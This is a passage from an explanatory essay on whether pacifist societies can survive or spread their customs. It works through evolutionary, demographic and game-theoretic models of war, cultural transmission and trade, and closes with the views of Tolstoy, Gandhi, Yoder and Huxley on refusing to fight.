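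Two other findings fit the original model badly. People's parochialism depended on which outsiders they were dealing with, whereas a parochial person in the simulation is hostile to every other group. This matters for a peaceful people with warlike neighbours, because those neighbours may be fierce towards an old enemy and friendly to everyone else. Also, the most common combination across the five studies, at 43 per cent of all measurements, was generosity to others with no preference between the groups. People who behave this way resemble the model's tolerant altruists, who are rare in both of its regimes. The type is evidently not rare in ordinary life, although sharing small sums with strangers is much easier than refusing to fight in a war.

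### What happens to a group with no fighters?

The rules of Choi and Bowles's simulation make it possible to calculate what a wholly pacifist group would face, although none of these researchers set out to study one.

Suppose that everyone in a group is tolerant, while two-thirds of its neighbour's members are parochial altruists and the rest are tolerant. Their meeting has a two-thirds chance of turning hostile, and a hostile meeting has a two-thirds chance of becoming a war, so the chance of war is about 44 per cent in each generation. If the neighbour wins, nobody in the pacifist group survives. Two groups like the neighbour would have a hostile meeting 89 per cent of the time but would never go to war, because they are evenly matched. The pacifist group's tolerance makes hostile meetings less likely, but those meetings are far more likely to end in war because the group is weaker than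 its neighbour.

Their prospects are much better in the peaceful regime. If 15 per cent of the neighbours are parochial and 4 per cent are parochial altruists, the chance of war is 0.6 per cent per generation, or about one war in 4,000 years. Defeat would kill a tenth of the group. The danger would be greater than this average, because one unusually warlike group among the twenty could do most of the damage.

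A whole region of pacifists would be even easier to exploit. In Lehmann and Feldman's formula, attackers who always win can bear twice as much harm as attackers who win half the time. Sankey and colleagues' model likewise never reached complete peace, because Hawks could always invade a population of Doves. But groups in that model met at random, and Doves can sometimes keep Hawks out when each has only a few neighbours.

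In the models, pacifist societies fare much worse than individual pacifists, who have an advantage within their own group because they can free-ride on its fighters.

Pacifist societies also fare worse in Choi and Bowles's simulation than they would have under some real conquerors, because nobody in it can surrender. A people that gave up its land or agreed to pay tribute before the killing began might lose far fewer lives than the simulation's figures suggest, and its customs could survive too.

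## Can peaceful ways spread as well as those of the victors?

Genes pass only from parents to children, but people can take up the customs of a neighbour, an employer or a conqueror. Highland customs could reach the Lowlanders' valley in several ways. The Highlanders could kill or drive out the Lowlanders and settle there themselves, or conquer them and make them live as Highlanders do. The Lowlanders could copy the Highlanders without being conquered, because the Highlanders seem to be doing well. Families could also move between the valleys, bringing their customs with them or adopting the ones they find.

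A pacifist society cannot spread its customs by replacing or forcibly converting other peoples, because both require victory in war. It can still spread them through imitation and migration, or by having more children than its neighbours, as some pacifist sects do.

When the success of some groups makes their customs more common, biologists and anthropologists call the process cultural group selection. Mesoudi's *Model 11*, a tutorial on simulating it, explains why it should work better than genetic group selection. Migration makes neighbouring groups genetically alike, but their customs can stay different if newcomers conform to local ways.

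### Fighting that spreads although nobody gains

In the models of war described so far, the victors gain something, such as land or mates. Henriques, Simon, Ispolatov and Doebeli removed those gains in a 2019 model and found that fighting could still spread through acculturation, the adoption of another group's customs by force or by choice.

In the model that Sturtz (2019) describes in *Imitation breeds war in new evolutionary theory*, each group contains warriors, who fight and have few children, and shepherds, who have many children but cannot defend themselves. Groups differ in the share of their children who become warriors, their belligerence (how likely they are to try to conquer another group), and how likely they are to impose their customs on a group they defeat instead of destroying it. Groups can also die out after a drought or a bad harvest, and they split when they grow too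 large.

To see why conversion matters, suppose a region has 20 belligerent groups and 80 that fight only in self-defence. Each belligerent group attacks one of the others and wins 60 per cent of the time, because it has more warriors. Winners on both sides treat losers the same way.

| | Belligerent groups | Other groups | Belligerent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fighting | 20 | 80 | 20% |
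| After it, if winners convert losers | 24 | 76 | 24% |
| After it, if winners destroy losers | 12 | 68 | 15% |

When a group destroys a rival, every surviving group gains room, including those that stayed at home, but only the attackers and their victims run the risks of fighting. If the attackers instead convert the rival to their own customs, they pass on their belligerence too, so it can spread even if they end up no richer than before. Some genes spread in a similar way, by getting into more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm even though they harm the animal.

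Warriors are a burden in peacetime, so suppose that belligerent groups grow 5 per cent less per generation than the others, and that defeated groups sometimes keep their own customs. While belligerent groups are rare, belligerence spreads in this example only if about a quarter or more of defeated groups adopt the victors' customs. If the neighbours are strict pacifists, who lose every time, about one in twenty is enough. A pacifist people that keeps its customs under foreign rule therefore removes one way for the conqueror's customs to spread.

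In the full model, the groups sometimes fought each other to extinction and sometimes all settled into peace. When belligerence, the tendency to impose customs and the number of warriors could all evolve, they increased together, and victors came to convert their victims instead of killing them. As a result, more people survived defeat but fewer peaceful customs survived. Simon cautions that the causes of present-day conflicts are much too complex for a mathematical model. The result shows that war can spread without scarce land or food, but not that real wars do.

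### A simulation of three thousand years

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested a related idea against history to explain how people came to cooperate in societies of millions. Such societies rely on what the researchers call ultrasocial norms and institutions, such as professional bureaucracies, schools for officials, religions open to all peoples, and trust in strangers. These are hard to maintain. For example, an ethnic mafia that helps only its own members can easily exploit a people that trusts outsiders.

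The simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across. Every farming square starts in 1500 BCE as an independent state, and the simulation then repeats a few steps until 1500 CE:

1. Squares on a border attack in random directions. A state's power is 1 plus a multiple of its size times its average number of ultrasocial traits, and mountains help the defender. If the attacker has power A and the defender D, the attack succeeds with probability (A − D)/(A + D), so an attacker three times as strong wins half the time and a weaker one never wins.
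2. The winner annexes the square, which may then take on the winner's ultrasocial traits, or its lack of them. This is likelier where military technology has arrived and less likely in mountains.
3. Each community can gain or lose traits by chance, and losing them is much easier.
4. States can break up into single squares, especially if they are large and have few ultrasocial traits.

In the model, military technology stands for chariots, cavalry and other inventions connected with horses. It begins beside the Eurasian steppe and spreads from square to square. Its only effect is to make losers more likely to end up with the winners' customs; it does not help anyone win.

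Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation's results with historical maps of states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in how often each of 2,647 farming squares belonged to such a state. Without the effect of mountains, the figure fell to 48 per cent. It fell to 16 per cent when military technology no longer affected whether losers adopted the winners' traits, and to 17 per cent when the technology started in random places. So here too the outcome depends on losers adopting the winners' traits, or on something with the same effect. The simulation does not distinguish between religious conversion, expulsion and genocide, since all three replace the loser's customs with the victor's.

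The simulation's results are good evidence that war near the steppe had something to do with where empires arose. They can't show that aggressive states beat peaceful ones, because the simulated states are all equally aggressive and differ in how well their people cooperate.

### How well does the simulation hold up?

In *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the simulation and got a similar fit. When they made states more likely to attack their weaker neighbours, which seems more realistic than attacking at random, the fit became much worse.

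| Share of the variation explained | Original | Rebuilt | Rebuilt, with states preferring weak targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BCE | 56% | 66% | 22% |
| 500 BCE–500 CE | 65% | 66% | 39% |
| 500–1500 CE | 47% | 49% | 26% |

When simulated states targeted weak neighbours, large empires quickly filled nearly all the available farmland, and where military technology began made little difference. Pacifists have most to fear from a world like that, but it had far more empires than the real one did. Perhaps real rulers were less able to conquer their weak neighbours than the simulated ones. A simulated state is as strong on a distant frontier as it is at home, whereas a real army has to carry its food.

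Madge and colleagues also found that the simulation does not reproduce the size or shape of individual states. Most of its states occupy one or a few squares, and each has at least a 5 per cent chance of breaking up every two years. Fewer than one in twelve would last a century at that rate. The good fit comes from averaging over many runs and long periods.

Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, objects that steppe peoples did not begin to press on their neighbours everywhere at once in 1500 BCE. He adds that the 2013 simulation misses the sudden growth of the largest states after about 600 BCE. Bennett's own simulation accounts for 73 per cent of the variation without any ultrasocial traits. Its states fight for farmland until they can expand no further. Their warrior class keeps growing, runs short of land and splits in civil war, and the rival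 halves then expand in new directions. All of the largest simulated empires end this way. States near the steppe become better at war because nomads threaten them, and states further away then improve in response to these stronger states.

Bennett gave his simulation more historical facts than Turchin and colleagues gave theirs, including when and where the first states and horse cavalry appeared, so its better fit is not very surprising. But if a simulation can fit this well when all its states are equally cooperative, the earlier simulation's fit cannot establish that war favoured cooperation. In both simulations, though, farming states grow by conquest. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, a separate statistical study by Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), reports that the development of large societies depended on how long people had farmed in a place as well as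 on how near it was to the steppe.

### Did war make people peaceful?

Turchin concludes from this work that if societies whose members cooperate win wars, war may have made life inside societies more peaceful over thousands of years. Conquest can also keep people away from fighting by making states larger. A farmer in the middle of an empire may never see a battle, even if the empire is always at war. In the simulation, squares belonging to one state cannot attack each other, so in a state of ten squares by ten, 64 of the 100 squares have no foreign land neighbour.

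That part of the argument is hard to check. Madge and colleagues compared simulated attacks with the locations of recorded battles and found a poor match overall, partly because the simulation produced many attacks in sub-Saharan Africa, where few battles are on record. The match was better in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, but historians have also counted battles most carefully in those regions.

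Turchin wants to abolish war but worries about what would follow. He imagines aliens from Alpha Centauri stopping all wars between states. Life improves for a time. Then, with no rivals to fear, the powerful enrich themselves at everyone else's expense, ordinary people stop cooperating with them, and society collapses into fighting between small bands. His remedy is competition that kills nobody, such as competition between companies. When a company fails, he points out, its employees can find work at another.

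If he is right, peace between societies lasts only if something other than war eliminates bad institutions. But war may not be the only thing that has improved institutions. In 2026 Turchin and colleagues tested an explanation that relies less on war. As farming supported denser populations, people had to deal with more people than they could know personally, so they needed formal rules. The explanation's predictions about how territory and institutions grow with population agreed with data on hundreds of states.

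The ecologist Peter Richerson, commenting on Turchin's post, credited peacemaking instead of war. Exhausted enemies sometimes agree on reforms that prevent the next war, and small societies sometimes unite to keep out a predator. He added that the union may then become a predator itself. In his examples, Muhammad's peacemaking led to the Muslim conquests, and the navy that Britain built up against Napoleon later helped it gain an empire. *The evolution of peace* argues more generally that whatever allows groups to make peace also allows them to fight larger and more destructive wars.

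### Copying a richer neighbour

Selection by conquest is slow. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites a 1995 estimate by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson that about 10 per cent of clans among New Guinea gardeners disappeared every 25 years. Many members of these clans survived and joined the winners. Suppose a custom protected clans completely, while a tenth of the clans without it disappeared every 25 years. The custom would take about 500 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans if those that had it took over all the vacant land, and about 1,000 years if all the surviving clans expanded equally. Real customs give less protection than this, so they would take longer to spread.

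Customs can spread much faster by imitation. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson extended the usual equation for how people copy those doing better than themselves to cover several groups in contact. They found that, under plausible conditions, customs that benefit a group can spread rapidly from one group to the next.

Suppose that one village settles its quarrels in a council and everyone there earns 6, while people in the next village feud and earn 2. A lone feuder gains nothing by switching, since nobody else will come to the council. If a share *x* of the feuding village uses a council, its users earn 6*x*, so switching pays only after a third of the village has switched. Now let a share *m* of the people with whom feuders compare themselves live in the council village, and let everyone copy better-off people with a probability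 proportional to the difference in income. The number of council users then grows whenever

4*m* + (1 − *m*)*x*(6*x* − 2) > 0.

The first term is the attraction of the rich neighbours. The second is the effect of comparisons inside the village, which works against the council until *x* reaches one third. Its lowest value is −(1 − *m*)/6, when *x* is one sixth. If more than 4 per cent of comparisons are with the council village (*m* > 1/25), the attraction is always stronger and the whole village changes over.

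Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether this is really group selection, since people presumably adopt a custom only if it benefits them as individuals. In the example, the first villagers to use the council earn less than they did by feuding. They copy it because they can see that a village where everyone uses it is better off. Only once a third of the village has joined them does each person have a selfish reason to follow.

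In the same 2002 paper, Boyd and Richerson found that groups can combine good customs that arose in different places. A village could copy one neighbour's council and another's militia, and would probably be safer for it. Imitation may therefore spread peace within a society much more readily than it spreads a refusal to fight invaders.

### Moving to a better society

People can also move to a society they admire. Boyd and Richerson modelled this in "Voting with Your Feet" (2009). In their model, customs that make a society attractive become the most common but don't eliminate the rest, as long as newcomers assimilate quickly enough to keep the societies different. Suppose a violent valley and a peaceful one start with equal populations, and in each generation 5 per cent of the violent valley's people move to the peaceful one while 1 per cent move the other way. If everyone who moves adopts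 the customs of their new home, the peaceful valley's share of the total population rises from half to about 65 per cent in ten generations and levels off at five-sixths.

The assumption that newcomers adopt local customs matters because migration otherwise wears away the differences between groups. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a review of research on acculturation, makes this point. Newcomers may not have to conform much. In the models in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, surprisingly little conformity among them kept groups about as different as real ones are. But customs that require people to cooperate to their own disadvantage were harder to protect. Copying successful people could maintain these customs only where institutions strongly punished those who broke them.

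A pacifist society would find it difficult to spread its ways. A peaceful, prosperous valley attracts families fleeing from raids, but it may also attract a few people who see that nobody there will stop them from taking what they want. They are like Hawks in the Hawk-Dove game, which do very well among Doves. Pacifists can refuse to trade with them or speak to them, but cannot force them to leave.

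### Conquerors who took up the culture of the conquered

Victors can also adopt the ways of the people they defeat. The Mongols did so in China, and Bennett mentions other cases, including the Tang empire and several Islamic states in North Africa. In each, he writes, people from outside the farmlands took over a farming country and later succumbed to its "luxuries". The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun thought this happened in a cycle. Tribesmen from the desert conquer a rich country, their grandchildren grow used to comfort and lose the solidarity that made them strong, and another tribe conquers them in turn.

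Conquerors have also adopted the religions and languages of the people they conquered. Mongol armies sacked Baghdad in 1258, and in 1295 their ruler in Persia, Ghazan, became a Muslim. The Vikings who settled in Normandy in the tenth century were soon speaking French and going to church.

None of these conquerors became peaceful as a result. Kublai Khan, the Mongol ruler of China, sent fleets against Japan and Java. The French-speaking descendants of the Vikings conquered England. The peoples they ruled had never renounced war either, so these cases show that conquerors can adopt the culture of the people they defeat, but not that they would adopt pacifism. Conquerors had obvious reasons to copy a tax system or a court, but much less reason to copy a refusal to fight, which would have lost them the country.

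Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BCE, came closest. After a bloody conquest of Kalinga, on the east coast, he embraced Buddhism, had his remorse carved on rocks around the empire and urged his descendants to give up conquest by arms. But he kept Kalinga, and in the same inscription he warned the forest peoples that he still had the power to punish them. At most, he moved from conquest to armed non-aggression.

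### When does attraction outrun conquest?

A peaceful way of life spreads if it attracts communities faster than conquest destroys or converts those that already follow it. The treatment of the conquered can matter as much as the number of conquests. Suppose that peaceful and violent communities are equally common, and that violent ones conquer 10 per cent of the peaceful ones in each generation. If a quarter of the conquered communities give up their customs, 2.5 per cent of peaceful communities are lost. Peaceful ways then spread if more than 2.5 per cent of violent communities adopt them through imitation or migration. If conquerors kill or convert everyone they defeat, more than 10 per cent must adopt them.

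Wealth helps the peaceful side only if it can keep that wealth. If raiders take half of what the council village earns, and would do the same to any village that copied it, council users in the feuding village earn 3*x* instead of 6*x*. The share of comparisons needed to convert the feuding village then rises from 4 per cent to 25 per cent. If the raiders take more than two-thirds, the council village is poorer than the feuding one and nobody copies it. Onlookers may copy the raiders instead. Wealth also makes a society a more tempting target, so a peaceful people that grows richer without protection may be attacked before many others copy it.

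In the past, the richest societies were usually armed. According to *Spread of the cycles*, early farming states supported about three times as many people per square kilometre as farmland outside them, and the extra food also fed armies. People who wanted to match such a state's wealth could easily have concluded that they needed soldiers too. Peaceful ways are most likely to spread by attraction where a peaceful society is visibly better off than its neighbours, conquerors are few or distant, and those who do arrive are content to collect taxes.

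## Can an aggressor always afford to destroy a peaceful rival?

Whether peaceful ways spread faster than conquest removes them depends partly on how much conquest harms the conquerors. An attacker that loses too many people may have to stop, or may even die out before its victim does. In the Hawk-Dove game, injuries hold Hawks back only because Hawks fight one another, whereas the attacker in a war between two peoples chooses its target and how hard to press the attack.

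### A war between two populations

The standard Lotka-Volterra equations for competing species treat the harm that two populations do each other as the result of chance meetings. In *Civil Wars*, Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020) instead let one population, of size *u*, choose how hard to attack another, of size *v*. Both live off the same land, which can support a total population of 1, so *u* = 0.3 means that the attackers make up 30 per cent of the population the land can support.

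rate of change of *u* = *u*(1 − *u* − *v*) − *acu*

rate of change of *v* = ρ*v*(1 − *u* − *v*) − *au*

- The factor (1 − *u* − *v*) is the share of the land still free. Both populations grow quickly when there is plenty of room, stop growing when the land is full and shrink if there are more people than it can feed.
- The number ρ compares the two populations' fitness. If ρ is 2, the rival grows twice as fast per head as the attackers do in the same conditions.
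- The term *au* is the rival's losses. They rise with the number of attackers and with *a*, the level of attack, which the attackers can set at zero or as high as they like.
- The term *acu* is the attackers' own losses, so *c* is the number of people they lose for each one they take from the rival. These losses include births that the war prevents as well as deaths.

The rival never attacks first, but it may defend itself, and the better it does so, the higher *c* is.

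### When both peoples grow equally fast

With ρ = 1, a few lines of algebra show who can win. Divide the attackers' equation by *c* and set it beside the rival's:

rate of change of *u*/*c* = (*u*/*c*)(1 − *u* − *v*) − *au*

rate of change of *v* = *v*(1 − *u* − *v*) − *au*

The war removes the same amount, *au*, from each. Subtracting the first line from the second therefore gets rid of the attack altogether. If D stands for *v* − *u*/*c*, then

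rate of change of D = D(1 − *u* − *v*).

D changes in proportion to its own size, so it can never cross zero. If the attackers win, *v* is 0 and *u* is positive, so D is negative and must have been negative from the start. The attackers can therefore win only if *u* starts out greater than *cv*.

Suppose that the attackers start at 0.3 and the rival at 0.5. If *c* is 0.5, the attackers need more than 0.25 to win. In an all-out attack, too fast for anyone to raise children, they would lose 0.25 while destroying the whole rival population. The remaining 0.05 could then spread over the empty land. If *c* is 1, the attackers need more than 0.5. The same attack would wipe them out and leave the rival at 0.2, and the rival population would then grow back until it filled the land.

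Choosing a different steady level of attack doesn't change who wins, because *a* has dropped out of the equation for D. Attackers who keep up any steady level of attack win from the first position and die out from the second, although in the second they can save themselves by stopping. The level of attack does affect how many of the winners survive. When *v* reaches 0, the number of attackers left is *c* times the size of D, and D moves further from zero for as long as there is free land. A slow war therefore takes longer but leaves more victors alive than the 0.05 who survive the all-out attack.

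### When one people grows faster

Pacifist communities have sometimes had very high birth rates. In the model, faster growth protects a people against a slow war but not against a sudden one. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the populations start at 0.3 and 0.5 as before, but the rival now grows twice as fast as the attackers (ρ = 2). A low, steady level of attack fails because the rival replaces its losses more quickly, and the attackers eventually die out. An all-out attack still succeeds because it is over before births can make a difference. As long as the two peoples together don't exceed what the land can support, the attackers still need *u* to be greater than *cv* at the start, but they now also have to attack hard.

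An attacker that grows faster than its rival can gain from a mild attack even when an all-out attack would fail. With *c* = 1, attacking was hopeless when both sides grew equally fast. If the rival grows only half as fast as the attackers (ρ = 0.5) and the attackers keep the peace at first, the two populations fill the land, with the attackers at about 0.41 and the rival at about 0.59. An all-out attack would still fail, because 0.41 is less than 0.59. But a mild attack works, because each death on either side frees a little land, and the attackers' children fill it faster. On full land, a mild attack increases the attackers' numbers whenever *u* is greater than ρ*cv*, and here *u* is about 0.41 while ρ*cv* is only 0.29.

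So a people that multiplies quickly can destroy a larger rival by a long series of small raids, even if it loses one person for every person it kills. The victims might see only occasional violence and a slow loss of farmland, without losing any single war.

Affili and colleagues also let the level of attack vary over time. This can turn a losing position into a winning one only when the two populations grow at different rates, and a single change of level is then always enough. The change matters when there are more people than the land can feed, for example after a crop failure. In these equations, the population that grows faster when food is plentiful also shrinks faster when it is short. An outnumbered attacker facing a faster-growing rival may therefore do best to wait while hunger reduces both populations, then attack at full force.

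### Numbers without resistance

Strict pacifists kill none of their attackers, so *c* includes only indirect losses. Suppose a war band kills 400 pacifists in one season. Ten of the attackers drown or die of fever, and their families have ten fewer children because the men are away. Then *c* is 20/400, or 0.05.

If both peoples grow at the same rate, the defenders are safe from destruction when they have at least 1/*c* people for every attacker. Defenders who kill one attacker for every person they lose (*c* = 1) need only equal numbers. If they kill one for every two they lose, they need twice as many people as the attackers, and at *c* = 0.05 they need twenty times as many. Greater numbers therefore protect mainly those who resist. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands outnumbered the people who invaded in 1835, but this did not help them.

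The model probably understates how much resistance helps a large population. It keeps *c* the same whatever the size of each side, but in a real battle, badly outnumbered attackers are likely to lose more people for each one they kill. It also makes killing as easy at the end of a war as at the beginning. If a people can scatter into forest or mountains, the last few hundred are much harder to find than the first few hundred, so flight can raise *c* even if no one fights back.

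A bigger limitation is that the model allows only one of the four fates, destruction. Nobody surrenders, pays tribute or changes sides, and the attackers gain nothing from their rival except the room it took up. In *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression*, Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2024) suggest applying the equations to market competition as well as civil wars. The equations fit a company that wants its competitor's customers, or settlers who want land, much better than a king who wants taxpayers.

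### Preferring a costly war to a profitable peace

An attacker may also fight when it can't spare the resources. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) models a region with a few states, such as Italy in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The states meet in random pairs, and each pair has something worth 1 to divide. They are offered a fixed division that they can't negotiate. If they don't accept it, they may fight, and each then spends some of its own resources on the war. A state's chance of winning depends on its strength and on how much it spends.

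Suppose two equally strong states each care only about their own gain. Each will spend the equivalent of a quarter of the prize on fighting and will win half the time. War is therefore worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of the prize to each state, so each should accept any peaceful share of at least a quarter.

Governments that fall behind may lose office or copy the policies of those that are doing well. This selection can favour a more demanding policy, because a state can get ahead of a rival by making the rival poorer. With *n* equally strong states, a state following the stable policy accepts no share smaller than *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), and it spends that same amount on a war.

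| States in the region | Smallest share a state accepts | What war is worth to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 28% | 22% |
| Very many | 25% | 25% |

In the first row, where there are only two states, a ruler offered 40 per cent of the prize refuses it and fights a war that on average consumes the whole prize. The ruler gives up 40 per cent but deprives the rival of 60, so the two end up level. In a region of ten states, the same refusal would leave both of them behind the eight that stayed out of the war, so accepting 40 per cent is the better policy.

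A stronger state demands even more. In a region of four states, a state twice as strong as its opponent insists on about 52 per cent under the stable policy, so it refuses an equal split. If it cared only about its own gain, it would settle for 44 per cent.

Experiments provide some support for this. The published version, Konrad and Morath (2015), cites a laboratory study by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields in which stronger players often turned down an equal split and fought instead, although this cost them a lot of money. In another experiment, by Ke, Konrad and Morath, former allies of equal strength had to divide the spoils of a victory. Players refused 30 per cent when the other side was to get 70, even though each could expect only about 12 per cent from fighting. Resentment of an unfair offer could explain that result just as well as a desire for relative success, and neither experiment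 shows that evolution produced the behaviour.

Konrad and Morath point out that frequent fighting brings no evolutionary advantage in itself. In their theory, a state fights only when the terms of peace would leave it too far behind.

Rulers in a larger region care less about relative success, but this would help strict pacifists little. A pacifist state puts no resources into fighting, so in this model a rival can take the whole prize using almost none of its own. Even a rival that cares only about its own gain will then refuse anything less. The pacifists can keep the peace only if the division on offer already gives their neighbour almost everything.

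### When does plunder pay less than trade?

That conclusion depends on the prize surviving the war. Land usually does, but a workshop, a harvest or a trading network may not. In *Foreign Trade and Military Power*, a chapter of *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that modern nations could no longer enrich themselves by conquest. He wrote that Germany could destroy Britain's trade only by destroying the British people, and would then lose one of its best customers. A nation's customers are bound to be its competitors too, because they have to earn what they spend. Switzerland had no battleships, yet it was winning orders in Canada that Britain, with the largest navy in the world, was losing.

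Angell conceded that raiding had once been profitable, when work earned little and people's wealth was easy to carry away. Many of the peoples in the anthropological record lived in something like those conditions, so his argument gives little reason to think they were safe from raiders.

Suppose the Highlanders earn 5 a year from trading with the Lowlanders, and value income in any year at 95 per cent of the same income a year earlier. Trade is then worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. They could instead seize the Lowlanders' herds and stores, worth 80, but this would end the trade permanently. Or they could occupy the valley, collect a tribute of 10 a year and spend 2 of it on a garrison.

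If the Lowlanders fight, the war costs the Highlanders 30 and destroys half the herds and stores. Occupation is also less profitable, because tribute falls to 5 and the garrison costs 4.

| The Highlanders' choice | If the Lowlanders fight | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 100 | 100 |
| Plunder once | 80 − 40 − 30 = 10 | 80 |
| Occupy and tax | 1/(1 − 0.95) − 30 = −10 | 8/(1 − 0.95) = 160 |

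Plunder pays less than trade in both columns. A people that does not resist can therefore be safe from plunder if its neighbours gain enough by trading with it. But the margin is narrow, and plunder would pay more if trade brought in less than 4 a year, or if the Highlanders valued next year's income at less than about 94 per cent of this year's. A chief who expects to lose power soon has little reason to wait twenty years for the profits of trade.

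Taxation is a greater danger to pacifists than destruction. Taxing the Lowlanders is the Highlanders' best choice if the Lowlanders don't fight, and their worst if they do. Angell's argument gives a conqueror a good reason not to kill productive people, but a much weaker reason not to rule them.

Angell's critics attacked him on this point. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, thought that conquest could bring some economic gain, but that a country could expect to gain considerably less than the war would cost. This is a better argument than Angell's for leaving armed countries alone, but it hardly applies to unarmed ones, which cost very little to conquer. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examined the German occupations of the two world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet dealings with Eastern Europe, among other cases. He found that ruthless invaders could exploit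 even industrial societies by suppressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate. The tribute in the table depends on that collaboration. If the Lowlanders refused to work for the occupiers and the tribute fell from 10 to below 7, trade would again be the better choice, even if no one had fought.

World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* explains that the First World War did not refute Angell, because he had argued that war between trading nations was irrational, not impossible. But an attack harms a people with no defences just as much whether or not the attacker profits from it.

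Concern for relative success can also give a society a motive to end trade. Suppose trade brings the Highlanders 5 a year and the Lowlanders 9. If they are the only two societies in the region, the Highlanders fall behind by 4 every year and would do better to end the trade, by Konrad and Morath's standard. If there is a third society nearby that takes no part, the average gain of the Highlanders' rivals drops to 4.5, and trading puts the Highlanders slightly ahead. The motive to end trade is therefore strongest between two isolated neighbours and weakens quickly as other societies come into contact with them.

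Trade does not protect a peaceful society from an aggressor that wants the land for its own families. If the emptied valley is worth 200 to the Highlanders as farmland, they gain more by driving out the Lowlanders than by trading with or taxing them. Even if they lost 30 in the war, they would still come out 170 ahead, unless the Lowlanders could inflict much greater losses.

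## Is it an answer that some groups would rather lose than fight?

A people facing certain defeat can still decide whether to kill in its own defence. The Lowlanders may think killing is worse than losing their valley, or even their lives. If they do, they can refuse to fight even if the Highlanders conquer them.

Schmookler thinks that peoples in this position have no real freedom. He compares them to a man told at gunpoint, "Your money or your life", and writes that gentle peoples have had to choose "between murder and suicide". Some pacifists would agree that those are the options and choose to die. They can no longer live in peace, which is what they wanted most, but they are not obliged to put survival first among the options that remain.

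The argument is easier to judge if we separate what people want from what makes their customs spread. Suppose the Lowlanders can either become a warrior people and drive off the Highlanders, or refuse to fight and lose.

| | If they care most about independence | If they care most about not killing | Peaceful societies in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fight and win** | Better | Worse | One fewer |
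| **Refuse and lose** | Worse | Better | One fewer, unless their customs survive defeat |

Game theory takes people's preferences as given, so Lowlanders who care most about not killing make no mistake by refusing to fight, since refusing gets them more of what they want. But in an evolutionary model only the last column matters, and it is nearly the same in both rows.

### Tolstoy, Gandhi and Yoder

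In 1884 Tolstoy wrote in *My Religion* that he would have to obey the teaching of Jesus even if "I alone am left to practice it". He compared himself to a man in a burning house who has found the door. He believed that obedience would save him from eternal loss, so he did not consider it a sacrifice. Tolstoy also quoted a declaration by American believers in non-resistance that "a nation has no right to defend itself against foreign enemies". They reasoned that a nation cannot have this right because no individual has it, and they accepted that this also ruled out force against criminals at home.

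On 3 July 1940, less than two weeks after France signed an armistice with Germany, Gandhi asked the British in *To Every Briton* (1940) to lay down their arms and let Hitler and Mussolini take what they wanted. "You will give all these, but neither your souls, nor your minds," he wrote. If the invaders would not let them leave, the British should let themselves be killed, "man, woman and child", but refuse allegiance. He thought Britain could win the war only by becoming more ruthless than the Nazis.

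Critics called this cowardly surrender. Gandhi replied, in the biography *Mahatma*, that people who give up everything inessential gain the strength to "defend the essential by dying". In his appeal he also wrote that he had not known non-violence to fail in more than fifty years, and he blamed any apparent failures on his own imperfections. This reasoning means that no outcome could ever count as a failure of non-violence, but people who are ready to die for a principle do not need a promise that it will succeed.

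The American Mennonite theologian John Howard Yoder came closest to doing without that promise. Harder (2007), in *The Dichotomy Between Faithfulness and Effectiveness*, quotes him telling a 1954 conference that Christians must give up even "the desire to be effective immediately". Yoder wrote that survival was not an end in itself for a Christian, and still less for a nation. He admitted that his kind of pacifism "does not promise to 'work'". Barkley (2011) quotes him describing the link between the obedience of God's people and the triumph of God's cause as one of "cross and resurrection" instead of cause and effect. *John Howard Yoder’s Political Jesus* quotes another passage, in which he calls Christian love "willing to suffer any loss or seeming defeat". The defeat is only "seeming" because Yoder was sure that God's purposes would prevail in the end.

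Someone without a religion can hold a similar view. Most people would refuse to torture a child to save their own lives, so they already rank some principle above survival. Strict pacifists extend that refusal to killing an attacker, which most people think is permissible.

Yoder was also writing for Christians rather than governments. He believed God had given the state the task of keeping order so that the church could do its own work. He was therefore defending a church inside an armed state, not a whole country left undefended.

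### Masters of the earth

In his 1894 introduction to *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued that people could follow the golden rule to the letter only under the protection of a society that rejected it. Victims who put themselves in a robber's place would have to let him go, because he wants to escape punishment. A country that applied the rule to other countries would have to give up the struggle for existence. Without protection, Huxley wrote, people who followed the rule might hope for heaven, but "other people will be masters of the earth". He asked what would become of a garden if the gardener treated slugs and weeds as he would like to be treated in their place.

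Huxley meant this as a warning, but Tolstoy could have agreed with nearly all of it and replied that he had never wanted to be master of the earth. They would then disagree about what is worth having, which biology cannot settle. But Huxley overstated his prediction by calling it certain, because violent neighbours are sometimes too few, too distant or too busy fighting each other to conquer anyone.

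### What the argument refutes

If even one society would rather be destroyed than fight, then not every society must turn violent. But this does little to weaken Schmookler's theory, because two of his four outcomes are destruction and absorption, and a people can suffer either without fighting.

The argument also doesn't refute the claim that most *surviving* societies will be violent. Schmookler describes selection as "simply indifferent" to human welfare, and it works the same way whether or not the losers minded losing.

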